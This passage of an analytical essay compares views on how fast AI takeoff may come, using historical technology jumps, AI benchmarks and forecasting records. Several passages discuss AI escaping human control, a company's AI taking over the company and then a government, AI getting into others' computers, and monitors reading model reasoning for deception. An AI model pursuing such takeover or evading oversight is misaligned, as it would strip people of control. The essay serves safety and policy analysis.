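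With a threshold, by contrast, the horizon might stay in the thousands through several generations of models and then vanish with the next one. Or one model might need help with half of its longer tasks and the next with almost none, and a laboratory's progress might jump severalfold with the same chips. A jump in the amount of code would not be enough to show a threshold, since that has already happened.

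Once AI does all of the research, the key number is *r*, which is above one if each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before while computing power stays fixed. Two or three doublings would be weak evidence, because a single lucky discovery could shorten one of them, but if each took a month, more evidence would come soon.

Gradual progress inside a laboratory could still be a hard takeoff for everyone else. One reader of Martin's essay pointed out that AI research is an obvious first use for a promising new system. Its developers already know the field, and they can use the system themselves without designing or selling a product. If they used it for little else, AI research could speed up gradually from twice to a hundred times its earlier pace before the rest of the economy had changed much.

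## What the record of technology and AI shows

Christiano once described his dispute with Yudkowsky as being about which technologies AI will resemble. He expected AI to develop like computers, airplanes, cars, solar panels and almost everything else, and he thought Yudkowsky expected it to develop like nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky replied that he could just as easily have used the Wright brothers' first airplane as his example. Both were relying on a belief about how often technologies improve in sudden jumps, and one group of researchers has tried to count those jumps.

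### Counting jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated until 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. The researchers listed inventions that might have caused a jump, partly from public suggestions, then looked for historical data on a measure that each invention should have improved. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin, for example, they used the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day.

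The researchers measured jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose the record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate. It took five, so the machine is 95 years early. The researchers counted anything more than ten years early as a discontinuity, and more than 100 years early as a large one. They called a discontinuity "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough that no plausible continuation of it came near the new point.

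They found 88 discontinuities, in 20 of the 38 trends. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events produced all 14:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, a steamship, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
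| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
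| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

Some of these jumps are less impressive than they look. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate, carried a small charge and wore out its barrel quickly. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but never filled its holds. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, and at that rate a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. It is easier to sharply improve one feature of a product if the others can get worse. The 16 trends that tracked features such as size had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 had 0.7. A score on a single AI test may be more like one of these features than a measure of overall usefulness.

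The *Great Eastern* also shows how much depends on the assumed trend. The figure of 400 years assumes that ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. But the size of British warships, which the researchers used for comparison, fits a hyperbola heading for infinity in the late 1860s. On that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. (Nobody built a larger one for about forty years, so the hyperbola did not last.)

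Other jumps happened because a technology had to pass a minimum standard before it counted. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must reach around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest airplane on the list had crossed at 288 knots, so the record was bound to jump when the first intercontinental missile worked. Rocket speeds had been rising for years, and more quickly than airplane speeds. AI Impacts notes that someone following both trends could have predicted the jump.

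Jumps and changes of slope can be hard to separate. Even if an old and a new technology both improve smoothly, switching to the new one can produce a large jump if it has to reach a threshold in one respect, such as range, before anyone can use what it has already gained in another, such as speed. Jumps and changes of slope also tend to occur together. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress at some point, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. After the ceramic superconductors arrived, for example, the record temperature for superconductivity rose 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. The researchers describe this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking.

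### How common jumps are

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. The researchers call this a loose upper bound on the share for technology in general, because they deliberately chose trends that looked likely to jump. The figure is also biased downward somewhat, because they studied some trends over short periods and jumps are hard to detect in the poor data from before 1800, but the choice of trends probably had a larger effect.

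In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere reviewed 50 technologies and judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had a big discontinuity. If a third of those would pass the stricter test for large and robust jumps, an assumption he tries himself, the share falls to four in 50, or 8%. The two counts use different methods and rely heavily on judgment, so the true share could easily be anywhere from a few percent to 20%.

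The share of all progress that comes in jumps may be more useful for thinking about takeoff. AI Impacts found that large, robust jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend, or 16% on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same. Christiano guessed about 10%, and less for problems people care about more. His guess looks reasonable, given that the 16% comes from trends chosen for their jumps. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, though, because the 16% leaves out jumps worth thirty years of progress, which Christiano would probably count as big.

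If the step from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it is like any other stretch of progress, the chance that it falls inside a large jump is at most about one in six. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued for a lower starting point, perhaps 5%, because AI is an old field in which people may have already found the easy surprises, and because a hard takeoff needs the jump to come near human level. He was setting aside the possibility that this way of estimating is wrong. Christiano's 30% for a fast takeoff is well above both numbers, so he must be giving weight to reasons specific to AI, or to takeoffs that fail his test without any jump.

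### The Wright Flyer

The Wright brothers flew on 17 December 1903. If we measure time in the air under power and control, they went from nothing to 59 seconds in one day. Almost any first working machine makes a jump of this kind, so we learn little from it.

Speed is more informative. The Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, which the fastest ocean liners were averaging by 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. Airspeed records then rose fairly steadily through 1976, with only one jump worth more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. A British jet made that 19-year jump in 1956, and the records rose faster afterward.

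The large jump came in 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber across the Atlantic at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Airplanes had been faster than liners for years, but until then none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. So the Flyer began a steeper curve from a low level, and the jump followed sixteen years later, when airplanes could fly far enough to cross the ocean. People watching airplanes had plenty of warning, unlike those who watched only the record for ocean crossings.

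Aviation was a small field in 1903. By the usual estimate the Wright brothers spent less than $1,000, while the US War Department had given Samuel Langley $50,000 for a flying machine that fell into the Potomac River nine days before their success. This fits Christiano's view that surprises come from fields with little investment, though Langley's failure also supports Yudkowsky's doubts about how much money helps. By 1919 the war had made aviation an industry and several teams were competing for a newspaper's large prize, yet the record still jumped. Heavy investment may help a field reach a threshold sooner, but crossing it can still produce a jump.

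### Fission weapons

Chemical explosives became about four times as powerful for their weight over roughly a thousand years, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons added about eleven more doublings at once, the largest level jump in the table.

The case for a jump is weaker if we measure destruction per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars and finds no clear sign that the first bombs caused destruction more cheaply, though the evidence is poor. Christiano thought that a few more years and a few tens of billions of dollars more would have made the bombs significantly better for the money, "but not totally insane". By that measure, nuclear weapons led to faster progress but not a sudden jump.

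Yudkowsky repeated his objection that somebody can always find a smooth graph afterwards, but armies have an obvious reason to care about cost. A government planning its budget would look at cost, while the inhabitants of a city would care more that a single airplane could now destroy it. For AI that might escape human control, the destructive power of a single airplane is probably the better comparison, because the danger depends on what one system can do.

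The atomic bomb is a real exception to the rule that crowded fields progress smoothly. Weapons development was a crowded field in 1945. Christiano roughly estimated that the United States accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending, and that the Manhattan Project took a couple of percent of munitions spending. He thought it no coincidence that the country that spent the most built the bomb. But no series of intermediate weapons came before it, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass and nobody knew about fission until the end of 1938.

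The atomic bomb was not a complete surprise to specialists. In 1934, the physicist Leo Szilard applied for a patent on the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Shah points out that when a weapon is based on entirely new physics, people have a reason to distrust the old trend before anyone has tested the weapon. He doesn't see anything comparable in AI. Yudkowsky would answer that general intelligence is comparable, so the disagreement again depends on whether a core of generality exists.

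### AlphaGo

AI Impacts studied two trends in AI and found no jump ten years ahead of the trend in either. Chess program ratings rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a 2008 program four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, though that trend covered just two years, which is little data for a comparison.

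During his exchanges with Yudkowsky, Christiano made an estimate for Go, which the study did not cover. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980. (A stone is a unit of handicap, the head start that a weaker player gets.) After subtracting the effect of extra computing power, he first estimated that the AlphaGo programs were about six years ahead of that trend.

Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen stones as the measure of Go strength in hindsight, because they made past progress look predictable, and he asked about Elo ratings. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, but he redid the calculation. Programs had been gaining around 200 Elo points a year, and the strongest version of AlphaGo was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is sixteen years of progress in five, which put AlphaGo eleven years ahead of the trend.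 Faster hardware explains at least two of those years, and ratings from self-play exaggerate differences at the top. Christiano considered an estimate of seven to nine years ahead, then settled on about ten, which he agreed was much more than his first estimate.

By Christiano's own estimate, AlphaGo was a jump of roughly ten years' progress, just at the threshold for a discontinuity. The jump was spread over about two years, as DeepMind's programs improved steeply from the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 to AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. Christiano's theory allows for moderate jumps in neglected fields such as Go, where very few people had worked before and DeepMind put in far more engineering than anyone else had.

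AlphaGo's win still surprised people who had extrapolated the old trend. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that Go programs were steadily improving by about one rank a year and at that rate might beat the world champion in about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later.

Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of winning that match, and he treated this as evidence that such forecasters do badly on AI. A reader checked and found higher forecasts. On 8 March 2016, the day before the first game, the forecast on Good Judgment Open was 65%, and it had been stable since early February. The forecast on Metaculus, another forecasting site, was 64%. Yudkowsky may have been remembering a different group, but on this evidence the forecasters correctly favored AlphaGo.

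This doesn't show that AlphaGo was predictable, because DeepMind had already announced the victory over Fan Hui in January, so the forecasters knew that a program could beat a professional. Another reader found that forecasts moved sharply at that announcement, and Yudkowsky later said that most of his own surprise came then too. It is fair to conclude that people failed to predict AlphaGo's first strong version but then judged its next step quite well.

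### AlphaFold 2

Yudkowsky's best example from AI is probably AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. He says it shocked researchers even though they had already seen the first AlphaFold.

Every two years since 1994, researchers have held a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Predictions are scored from 0 to 100, and a score of about 90 means a prediction is roughly as accurate as a laboratory measurement. In the hardest category, the best team's typical score was about 40 or lower from 2006 to 2016. The first AlphaFold reached almost 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020.

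The size of this jump depends on the trend we measure it against. If we generously assume that scores had been rising by one point a year before 2018, AlphaFold 2's 27-point gain was 27 years of progress in two years, which put it 25 years early. If we instead take the first AlphaFold as the start of a new trend of about ten points a year, the gain was less than three years of progress, and AlphaFold 2 was only about eight months early. The first description has two jumps in level, while the second has a single change of slope. Four years of data are too few to tell which description is right, and the score had little room left to rise afterwards.

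Protein folding was a famous problem, and around a hundred teams entered the contest in 2020, so it was not neglected in the way Go was. But most of the teams were university groups with small budgets and few specialized chips. This was therefore a jump in a crowded field if "crowded" means that many clever people were working on the problem, but not if it means that a lot of money was being spent on it, which is what Christiano usually means. The distinction matters for AI now because language models have both many researchers and a lot of money, while most alternatives to them have neither.

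### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky found one disagreement about AI that would be settled by a fixed date. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which the world's best school students attempt six problems over two days. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, written in early 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at a contest from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule based on the problem's number and subject.

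An AI reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Math Olympiad, the last opportunity. The OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, said that an experimental language model worked on the problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind reached the same standard that week. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

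Christiano's forecast was more accurate for the hardest problem. Both companies' models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. The year before, a DeepMind system had solved problem six but not problem three. Problem three counted as the hardest that year under Christiano's rule because it was in combinatorics and problem six was in algebra.

Yudkowsky won, but not by much. Christiano had worked out in advance how much credit each outcome should earn. He had given a gold medal an 8% chance and Yudkowsky had given it 16%, so a gold medal should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's. Without one, Christiano would have gained only about 10%, because he had put the chance of that outcome at 92% and Yudkowsky had put it at 84%. Both men thought a gold medal was unlikely, and other people made better forecasts. The prediction market stood at 58% early on, until one trader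 bet it down to 40%.

Christiano had also said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%, because it would suggest that the timing of takeoff depends more on engineering effort and on what people choose to work on, and less on slow, smooth improvement from larger models. (Doubling the odds on 30% gives 46%, so this roughly matches the credit he gave Yudkowsky.) But he warned that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in proving theorems by machine and there was hardly any trend to break.

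Christiano's warning seems more convincing than his planned update. The 2024 system earned 28 points, one short of gold, though it needed up to three days for some problems. The 2025 models earned 35 within the normal time limit. A slightly weaker system therefore came a year before the models that won gold, as Christiano's theory predicts. He was wrong about how soon AI would win gold, but that error is better evidence that he was too confident about the speed of progress than that progress comes in jumps.

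### Other predictions

Most of Christiano's 2021 predictions were less precise. He expected "crappy coding assistants", then slightly less crappy ones, and a large increase in coding speed before anything catastrophic. These predictions have held up well. The first version of Codex was a weak tool, GitHub was selling an assistant based on it by mid-2022, and AI now writes most of the code at some laboratories. But this is also consistent with what Yudkowsky predicted. He expected "various jumps" in Codex's ability along with some imitators, and asked Christiano how his expectations differed.

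Christiano and Yudkowsky differed more clearly about money. Christiano expected enormous growth in chip manufacturing and in the value of AI companies, with research spending eventually reaching trillions of dollars a year. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, since he doubted that regulators would let AI earn that much. The chip designer Nvidia was worth a little over half a trillion dollars when they spoke in September 2021, and it passed $5 trillion in October 2025. Spending on AI has grown from around $10 billion a year, by Christiano's estimate, to hundreds of billions. As he predicted, companies have invested heavily in AI well before it can do everything people can. Spending has not reached the trillions he described, but its direction and pace clearly favor him, and this is probably the best evidence for his view in the record of predictions.

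Yudkowsky made few predictions of his own because he thinks the future is mostly unpredictable, apart from some things about where it ends up. When he said that the final stage might begin in 2022 and be over by 2024, he meant only that he could not rule it out. He thought that if Christiano found the world more orderly, it was up to Christiano to make predictions and get the credit for them.

Christiano found this frustrating. Yudkowsky kept saying that people with views like Christiano's would be "caught flat-footed" by events such as AlphaGo, which implies that his own view had predicted those events better. Christiano wanted him to either predict a similar event in advance or stop claiming credit for past ones. That seems right. Someone who expects surprises without saying which ones can't be proved wrong, so they shouldn't get much credit when a surprise happens. We can still test the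 belief that the world is unpredictable by checking whether more confident people are wrong too often. Christiano's 8% is one such case, and he had said beforehand that a gold medal would be evidence that his ranges were too narrow.

Yudkowsky suggested some events that he thought Christiano should find more likely than he himself did, including ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year and somebody spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano expected neither to happen before people had already faced the main danger from AI. Their only remaining real disagreement was about the world economy doubling in four years, and it is too early to settle.

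In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most, predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. The best models reached 94% by September.

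Steady improvement can produce a surprise of that size, even though the result looks like a jump. Scores on a test rise slowly while most of its problems are too hard, quickly while models pass the level of the typical problem, and slowly again near the top. Suppose a model's odds of solving a problem double every three months. The odds are about one to two at 32% and about sixteen to one at 94%, a difference of five doublings. At that steady rate, the score would rise from 32% to 94% in fifteen months.

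Todd's results show that people underestimated the speed of progress, which is different from missing a break in the trend. The revenue also counts somewhat against a hard takeoff, since AI that falls well short of superintelligence is already earning a great deal. But a hundred billion dollars is less than a thousandth of world output, so the revenue so far is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim that weaker AI will barely affect the economy as a whole.

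### The frontier up to late 2026

A single test is a poor measure of progress at the frontier, because models eventually get nearly everything right. Epoch combines the results of many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates how hard each test is and how able each model is, so an old model that took easy tests can be compared with a new one that took hard ones. Points on the index have no meaning outside it, and whether the curve looks straight depends partly on how Epoch links the easy tests to the hard ones. But Epoch didn't design the index to settle arguments about takeoff, which makes it better evidence than a measure somebody picked afterwards for that purpose.

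The best score began rising faster in 2024. Epoch's analysis in December 2025 found that it had been rising by about 8 points a year until around April 2024 and by about 15 a year after that. In September 2026, Epoch put the rate since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

The likely cause is reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024, about five months after the estimated change. But the data are too noisy to date the change to the month, and companies were using similar methods before they released anything. METR found a similar acceleration in the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, but about every four months if we count only the models since 2024.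 The second figure is less certain because it depends on a handful of models.

No model since then has made a large level jump. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, that gain is about four months of progress, and it would have had to be 140 points to count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. The new record was above the earlier trend, but less than two weeks later Epoch reported that a new OpenAI model had roughly tied it.

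However, a jump equal to ten years of ordinary progress is too demanding a standard for AI. It suits ships and cathedrals, which often changed little in ten years, but ten years before Fable 5.2, no program could write a coherent page of text. Even a two-year jump, which is 28 points at the present rate, might take governments and rival companies completely by surprise. No single release has come close to a jump of that size either.

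This record is fairly strong evidence against one version of hard takeoff, in which larger or better-trained language models suddenly leap far ahead of earlier ones. Developers have had many chances to produce such a leap, with new training methods and vastly more computing power, but progress sped up without one. The record also matches what Soares's argument would predict on a small scale, since a new training method overtook the old one and improved faster. The new method didn't surprise the world in the way he has in mind, because it started close to the old systems' level and several companies adopted it within months.

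The record gives less evidence about whether AI is already speeding up its own development. If the feedback were strong, the index should bend upwards again, as in hyperbolic growth. One model above the trend is not enough to show such a bend, and a growing supply of chips could also cause one. A straight line does not rule out a later threshold either, because the index measures how well models do on tests, not how much AI research they could do without people.

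It can't rule out a new paradigm either, because a system that is still behind has no effect on the frontier, however fast it improves. Suppose a laboratory has a new kind of AI that would score 60 on the index today and gains ten points a week. For eleven weeks, the frontier would look the same as it does now. In the twelfth, the new system would pass the frontier at 174, and if it kept improving at the same rate, the frontier would then rise as much every ten days as it used to in a year.

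## What the answer changes for warning and preparation

Someone preparing for takeoff may not need to know whether AI will improve continuously. In *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, Martin says that the calendar time AI takes to improve matters more. Governments and companies need months or years to act, and a smooth takeoff that lasts six weeks gives them hardly more time than a jump does.

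A commenter disagreed with him, arguing that whether discontinuities occur determines which lines of safety research can work, while the time available has very little influence on what researchers should work on. The commenter was less sure about policy but guessed that discontinuities would matter there too.

Martin accepts part of this. In one family of safety methods, a weaker AI supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. He thinks these methods could work even in a very fast takeoff, as long as progress is continuous, because each supervisor is only a little weaker than the system it watches. A big jump would leave the strongest system without a supervisor close to it in ability, and developers would have to give it the right values on the first attempt.

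We can reconcile the two views by asking how much ability AI gains during each round of correction. Suppose AI gains 60 points on some scale during takeoff, and researchers need six months to find a failure, fix it and check the fix. If takeoff lasts three years, they get six rounds, and AI gains ten points in each. If it lasts six months, they get one round and AI gains all 60 points during it, so for human researchers a fast smooth takeoff is about as bad as a jump. But if AI does the checking and a round takes three days, the six-month takeoff has room for about 60 rounds of one point each. In a jump, AI gains all 60 points within a single round, however fast the supervisors work. So Martin seems right about anything that people have to do themselves, and the commenter about methods that AI can run.

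The reasons Leo Gao gives in *takes on takeoff* for caring about discontinuities mostly support the commenter. His main concern is that safety techniques may stop working after a discontinuity. He adds that researchers can't easily study in advance something that works differently afterwards, that earlier successes may give people a false sense of security, and that slowing down together becomes harder. There may also be less time between a "warning shot", a failure that alarms everybody, and the final catastrophe. The first clear warning could even come too late to prevent it.

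### Whether the run-up helps

Yudkowsky thinks a profitable run-up changes little if nobody can control the final system. One LessWrong commenter understands him to believe that even a ten-year pause, with AGI available to help with safety research, would not be enough. (The commenter thinks it might be.)

*Continuity Assumptions*, a forum post, helps explain why people disagree so much about this. People who expect a sudden jump in capabilities tend to divide AI into weak systems, which won't kill anyone but can't help with the safety problem, and strong systems, which could help but would kill people first. People who expect fast but continuous progress think there will be intermediate systems capable enough to help but weak enough to control.

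In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah says a gradual takeoff lets people correct AI as they go. He also expects AI to have lesser failures before any that cause extinction, and he presumes that people will learn from the lesser ones. He knows that several people disagree that people will learn, because they expect developers to patch over each failure and release the system again.

The shape of takeoff still matters despite Yudkowsky's objection. He is right that revenue doesn't make anyone safer, but his conclusion also requires that very little of what people learn from weaker systems applies to the final one. That is much more likely if the final system arrives by a jump or works in a new way.

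People could use the run-up to takeoff for more than safety research. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* suggests that AI tools might help governments make better decisions. It also warns that wide access to AI tools could spread misinformation and let more people develop biological weapons, but says the benefits outweigh these risks.

### Four cases

The practical consequences depend on both the speed of takeoff and where the new ability comes from:

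| Case | What people see beforehand | Whether methods tested on weaker systems carry over | Whether one developer can get far ahead | Whether limits on large computing clusters bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth frontier over several years | Several generations of weaker AI, with large economic effects and some failures | Mostly, and there is time to repair those that don't | Difficult, unless it keeps a large share of research secret | Yes, while progress needs very large training runs |
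| Smooth frontier over months | Rapid progress in laboratories, but much less change elsewhere | Perhaps, if AI does most of the checking | Yes, since a few months' lead covers much of the takeoff | Only if they also cover existing clusters |
| Slope change with visible precursors | A weaker kind of AI improving unusually fast | Only if researchers also test them on the new kind | Depends on how many developers switch early | Only if the new kind needs a lot of computation |
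| New system that arrives strong | Almost nothing, except inside one laboratory | Probably not | Yes | Hardly at all |

Takeoff over several years is the easiest to prepare for, though people may get used to each change and never decide it is time to act. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares a takeoff over months to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. Laws and institutions that don't exist when a takeoff this fast starts will probably arrive too late.

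With a slope change, people can see the new kind of AI coming but may still be studying the old kind. For example, a method that reads a language model's written reasoning for signs of deception won't work on a system that doesn't reason in words. Researchers would have to study the new kind while it was still worse than existing systems, and few would have a commercial reason to.

Competition between developers doesn't solve this. Gao describes a technique that fails on small systems and starts to work once companies have enough computing power. Many companies would have tried it anyway, so nobody gets far ahead, but the resulting AI may need quite different safety methods. Gao also thinks the reason an ability appears matters. Some of a model's properties may stay the same if it crosses a threshold by doing more of the same kind of thinking, and safety methods can rely on those properties.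 But if its internal workings change, everything learned from smaller models is in doubt.

Developers can avoid some jumps by increasing computation in smaller steps. One participant in these discussions asked why anybody would increase it ten-thousandfold at once, when a trial with a hundredfold increase would add only 1% to the cost. An intermediate trial works for a jump that comes from scale, but helps less with a new method that is already strong in its first cheap run. Even then, the developers could stop partway and test what they have.

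*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, so people should be willing to give up some time now to have more later. This makes sense in the smooth cases, because researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. But people can only save a pause for the end if they know the end is near, and Gao expects a discontinuity to make that harder to know, too. If a new system is already strong when it first appears, there may be no later period to save time for.

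### Getting far ahead without a jump

Bostrom uses *decisive strategic advantage* to mean a lead in technology and other resources big enough for its owner to take over the world. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Sotala (2016) argued that an AI could gain such a lead without a hard takeoff, though people usually imagine it happening through one.

Kokotajlo made a related argument about companies and governments in 2019. He imagined the leading AI companies using everyone else's public research while keeping their own discoveries secret. He thought that, since the Industrial Revolution, a thirty-year technological lead had probably been enough to conquer the world. If a soft takeoff makes progress ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be enough, and such leads are fairly common today.

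He withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose an industry discovers 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else has, which is a three-year lead. A thirty-year lead would be 3,000 ideas. According to the original argument, a three-year lead should be enough to take over the world once everybody innovates ten times faster. But the industry would then discover 1,000 ideas a year, so the leader's 300 would be a lead of less than four months, and the leader would still need 3,000 to take over.

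The lead would last if every company kept everything secret and relied only on its own work. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Public research is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. If most of a company's progress comes from it, the gap in seconds shrinks.

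He still thinks a company that did 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. With the same numbers, if the leader makes 30% of all discoveries and keeps them secret, its rivals publish everything, and nobody rediscovers its secrets, it needs nine more years to reach 3,000 ideas at ten times the old pace, or about eleven months at a hundred times. His guess therefore seems plausible only for a soft takeoff near the fast end of his range.

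Spying and leaks might not speed up as much as research does. That would help the leader, but Kokotajlo isn't sure it would help enough. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he imagines a company taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and some foul play, rather than fighting the United States. The company's own AI would probably have taken over the company first.

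More recently he has worked on preventing such a race. On a Lawfare podcast, he discussed "AI 2040", a plan for delaying superintelligence in which the United States and China become very open with each other about AI research. That openness would directly counter a lead built on secret ideas, but it would help less if a system went from unimpressive to overwhelming between two inspections.

### Limits on large computing clusters

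Governments can find a large data center much more easily than an idea, which is why many proposals for slowing AI limit the computation developers may use. Such a limit gets weaker as software improves. Suppose superintelligence needs 100 times more computation than the limit allows. If software becomes three times more efficient every year, the limit lasts a little over four years. If AI takes over AI research and efficiency doubles every month, the limit lasts less than seven months. A government could keep lowering the limit, or restrict the computing power available for AI research, but it would have to act fast.

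Byrnes thinks the limit would hardly matter for a brain-like AI from the start. He expects tens of thousands of people and organizations around the world to be able to train one once the method is known. In *Foom & Doom 1* he says that knowing where all the giant data centers are and what they run would help governments only marginally. He expects the important work to be toy-model experiments that researchers publish, and he considers even discussing how to regulate those a waste of time.

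He also worries that campaigns against large language models help researchers who want to replace them with something more powerful. These researchers can agree that language models are bad and present their own work as the safer choice. He says nearly everyone he can think of who does this research already describes it in words that suggest safety, such as "robustness" or "controllability".

His pessimism about limits on data centers depends on his very low estimate of the computation AGI requires. If the first working version needs a large data center, as one of his critics expects, the limits would constrain developers until somebody made it more efficient. Even if his estimate is right, the limits might help somewhat after training. He thinks one gaming processor could run one AGI at about human speed, so a developer limited to a thousand processors could run only about a thousand copies,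 at least until the AI got into other people's computers.

### A soft start and a hard finish

Progress could also be gradual until AI is somewhat below human level in general intelligence and then become abrupt, as Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes. The entry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who finds it extremely implausible that people will face very advanced AI before they have weaker AI that a well-resourced group could use to decisive effect. He expects any fast takeoff to happen in a world already far into a slow one.

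The entry considers how Christiano's reasons for caring about takeoff speed apply to the combination. It would still be obvious in advance that AI was going to transform the world, and policymakers would have time to respond. But experiments on earlier AI might not help, because AGI could be a different kind of system or much harder to control. Christiano also expects other groups to have AI nearly as good as the leader's, which may not be true after an abrupt finish.

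This counts as a soft takeoff, and the economy could even pass Christiano's test. Yet for safety research it would resemble the arrival of a strong new system, with the added danger that years of success with earlier AI would have made people confident. Roughly the same thing would happen if Byrnes's new paradigm appeared after language models had already changed the economy. A government preparing for this case should treat disruption as a reason to act, without taking safe experience with language models as evidence about whatever replaces them.

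Issawiki proposes describing the world before takeoff separately from the speed of takeoff, and suggests that Yudkowsky and Christiano may then not contradict each other at all. The separation is useful, but the suggestion goes too far, because Yudkowsky expects economic growth to stay near its usual rate until the end, which is a prediction about the world before takeoff.

### Replacing "slow" and "fast"

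Raemon wrote *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* partly because he expected policymakers to misunderstand the word "slow". He prefers "smooth" and "sharp", though he would also accept "soft" and "hard".

Calling takeoff "slow" can lead people to confuse its length with its date. One commenter compared this to taking an ice cream cake to a party. Driving gets you there at two o'clock and the train gets you there at five, but the cake melts less on the train because the journey is shorter. "Smooth" avoids this confusion, but it may sound reassuring, and it doesn't specify how long takeoff lasts. Another commenter imagined that training superintelligence takes 10³⁴ operations and training AI that transforms the economy takes 3 × 10³³. Ordinary growth in computing power might cover that difference in a year, so the takeoff would be both smooth and short.

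"Long" and "short" describe duration, but people already use "long timelines" and "short timelines" for how far away AI is. A phrase like "a months-long takeoff" avoids this confusion. It also makes the scale clear, which helps because some people use "slow" to mean more than ten years and others use it to mean more than six months.

A commenter suggested giving three numbers: the years until AI transforms the world, the years from there to human-level AGI, and the years from AGI to superintelligence. The commenter's forecast in 2024 was 1.5/1/0.5, and a friend's was 4/2/0.1. The friend expected superintelligence about three years later, but expected the last step to take five weeks instead of six months. We can't describe that difference with just "slow" and "fast". The numbers don't show whether progress within each period is smooth, so the terms "smooth" and "sharp" are still useful.

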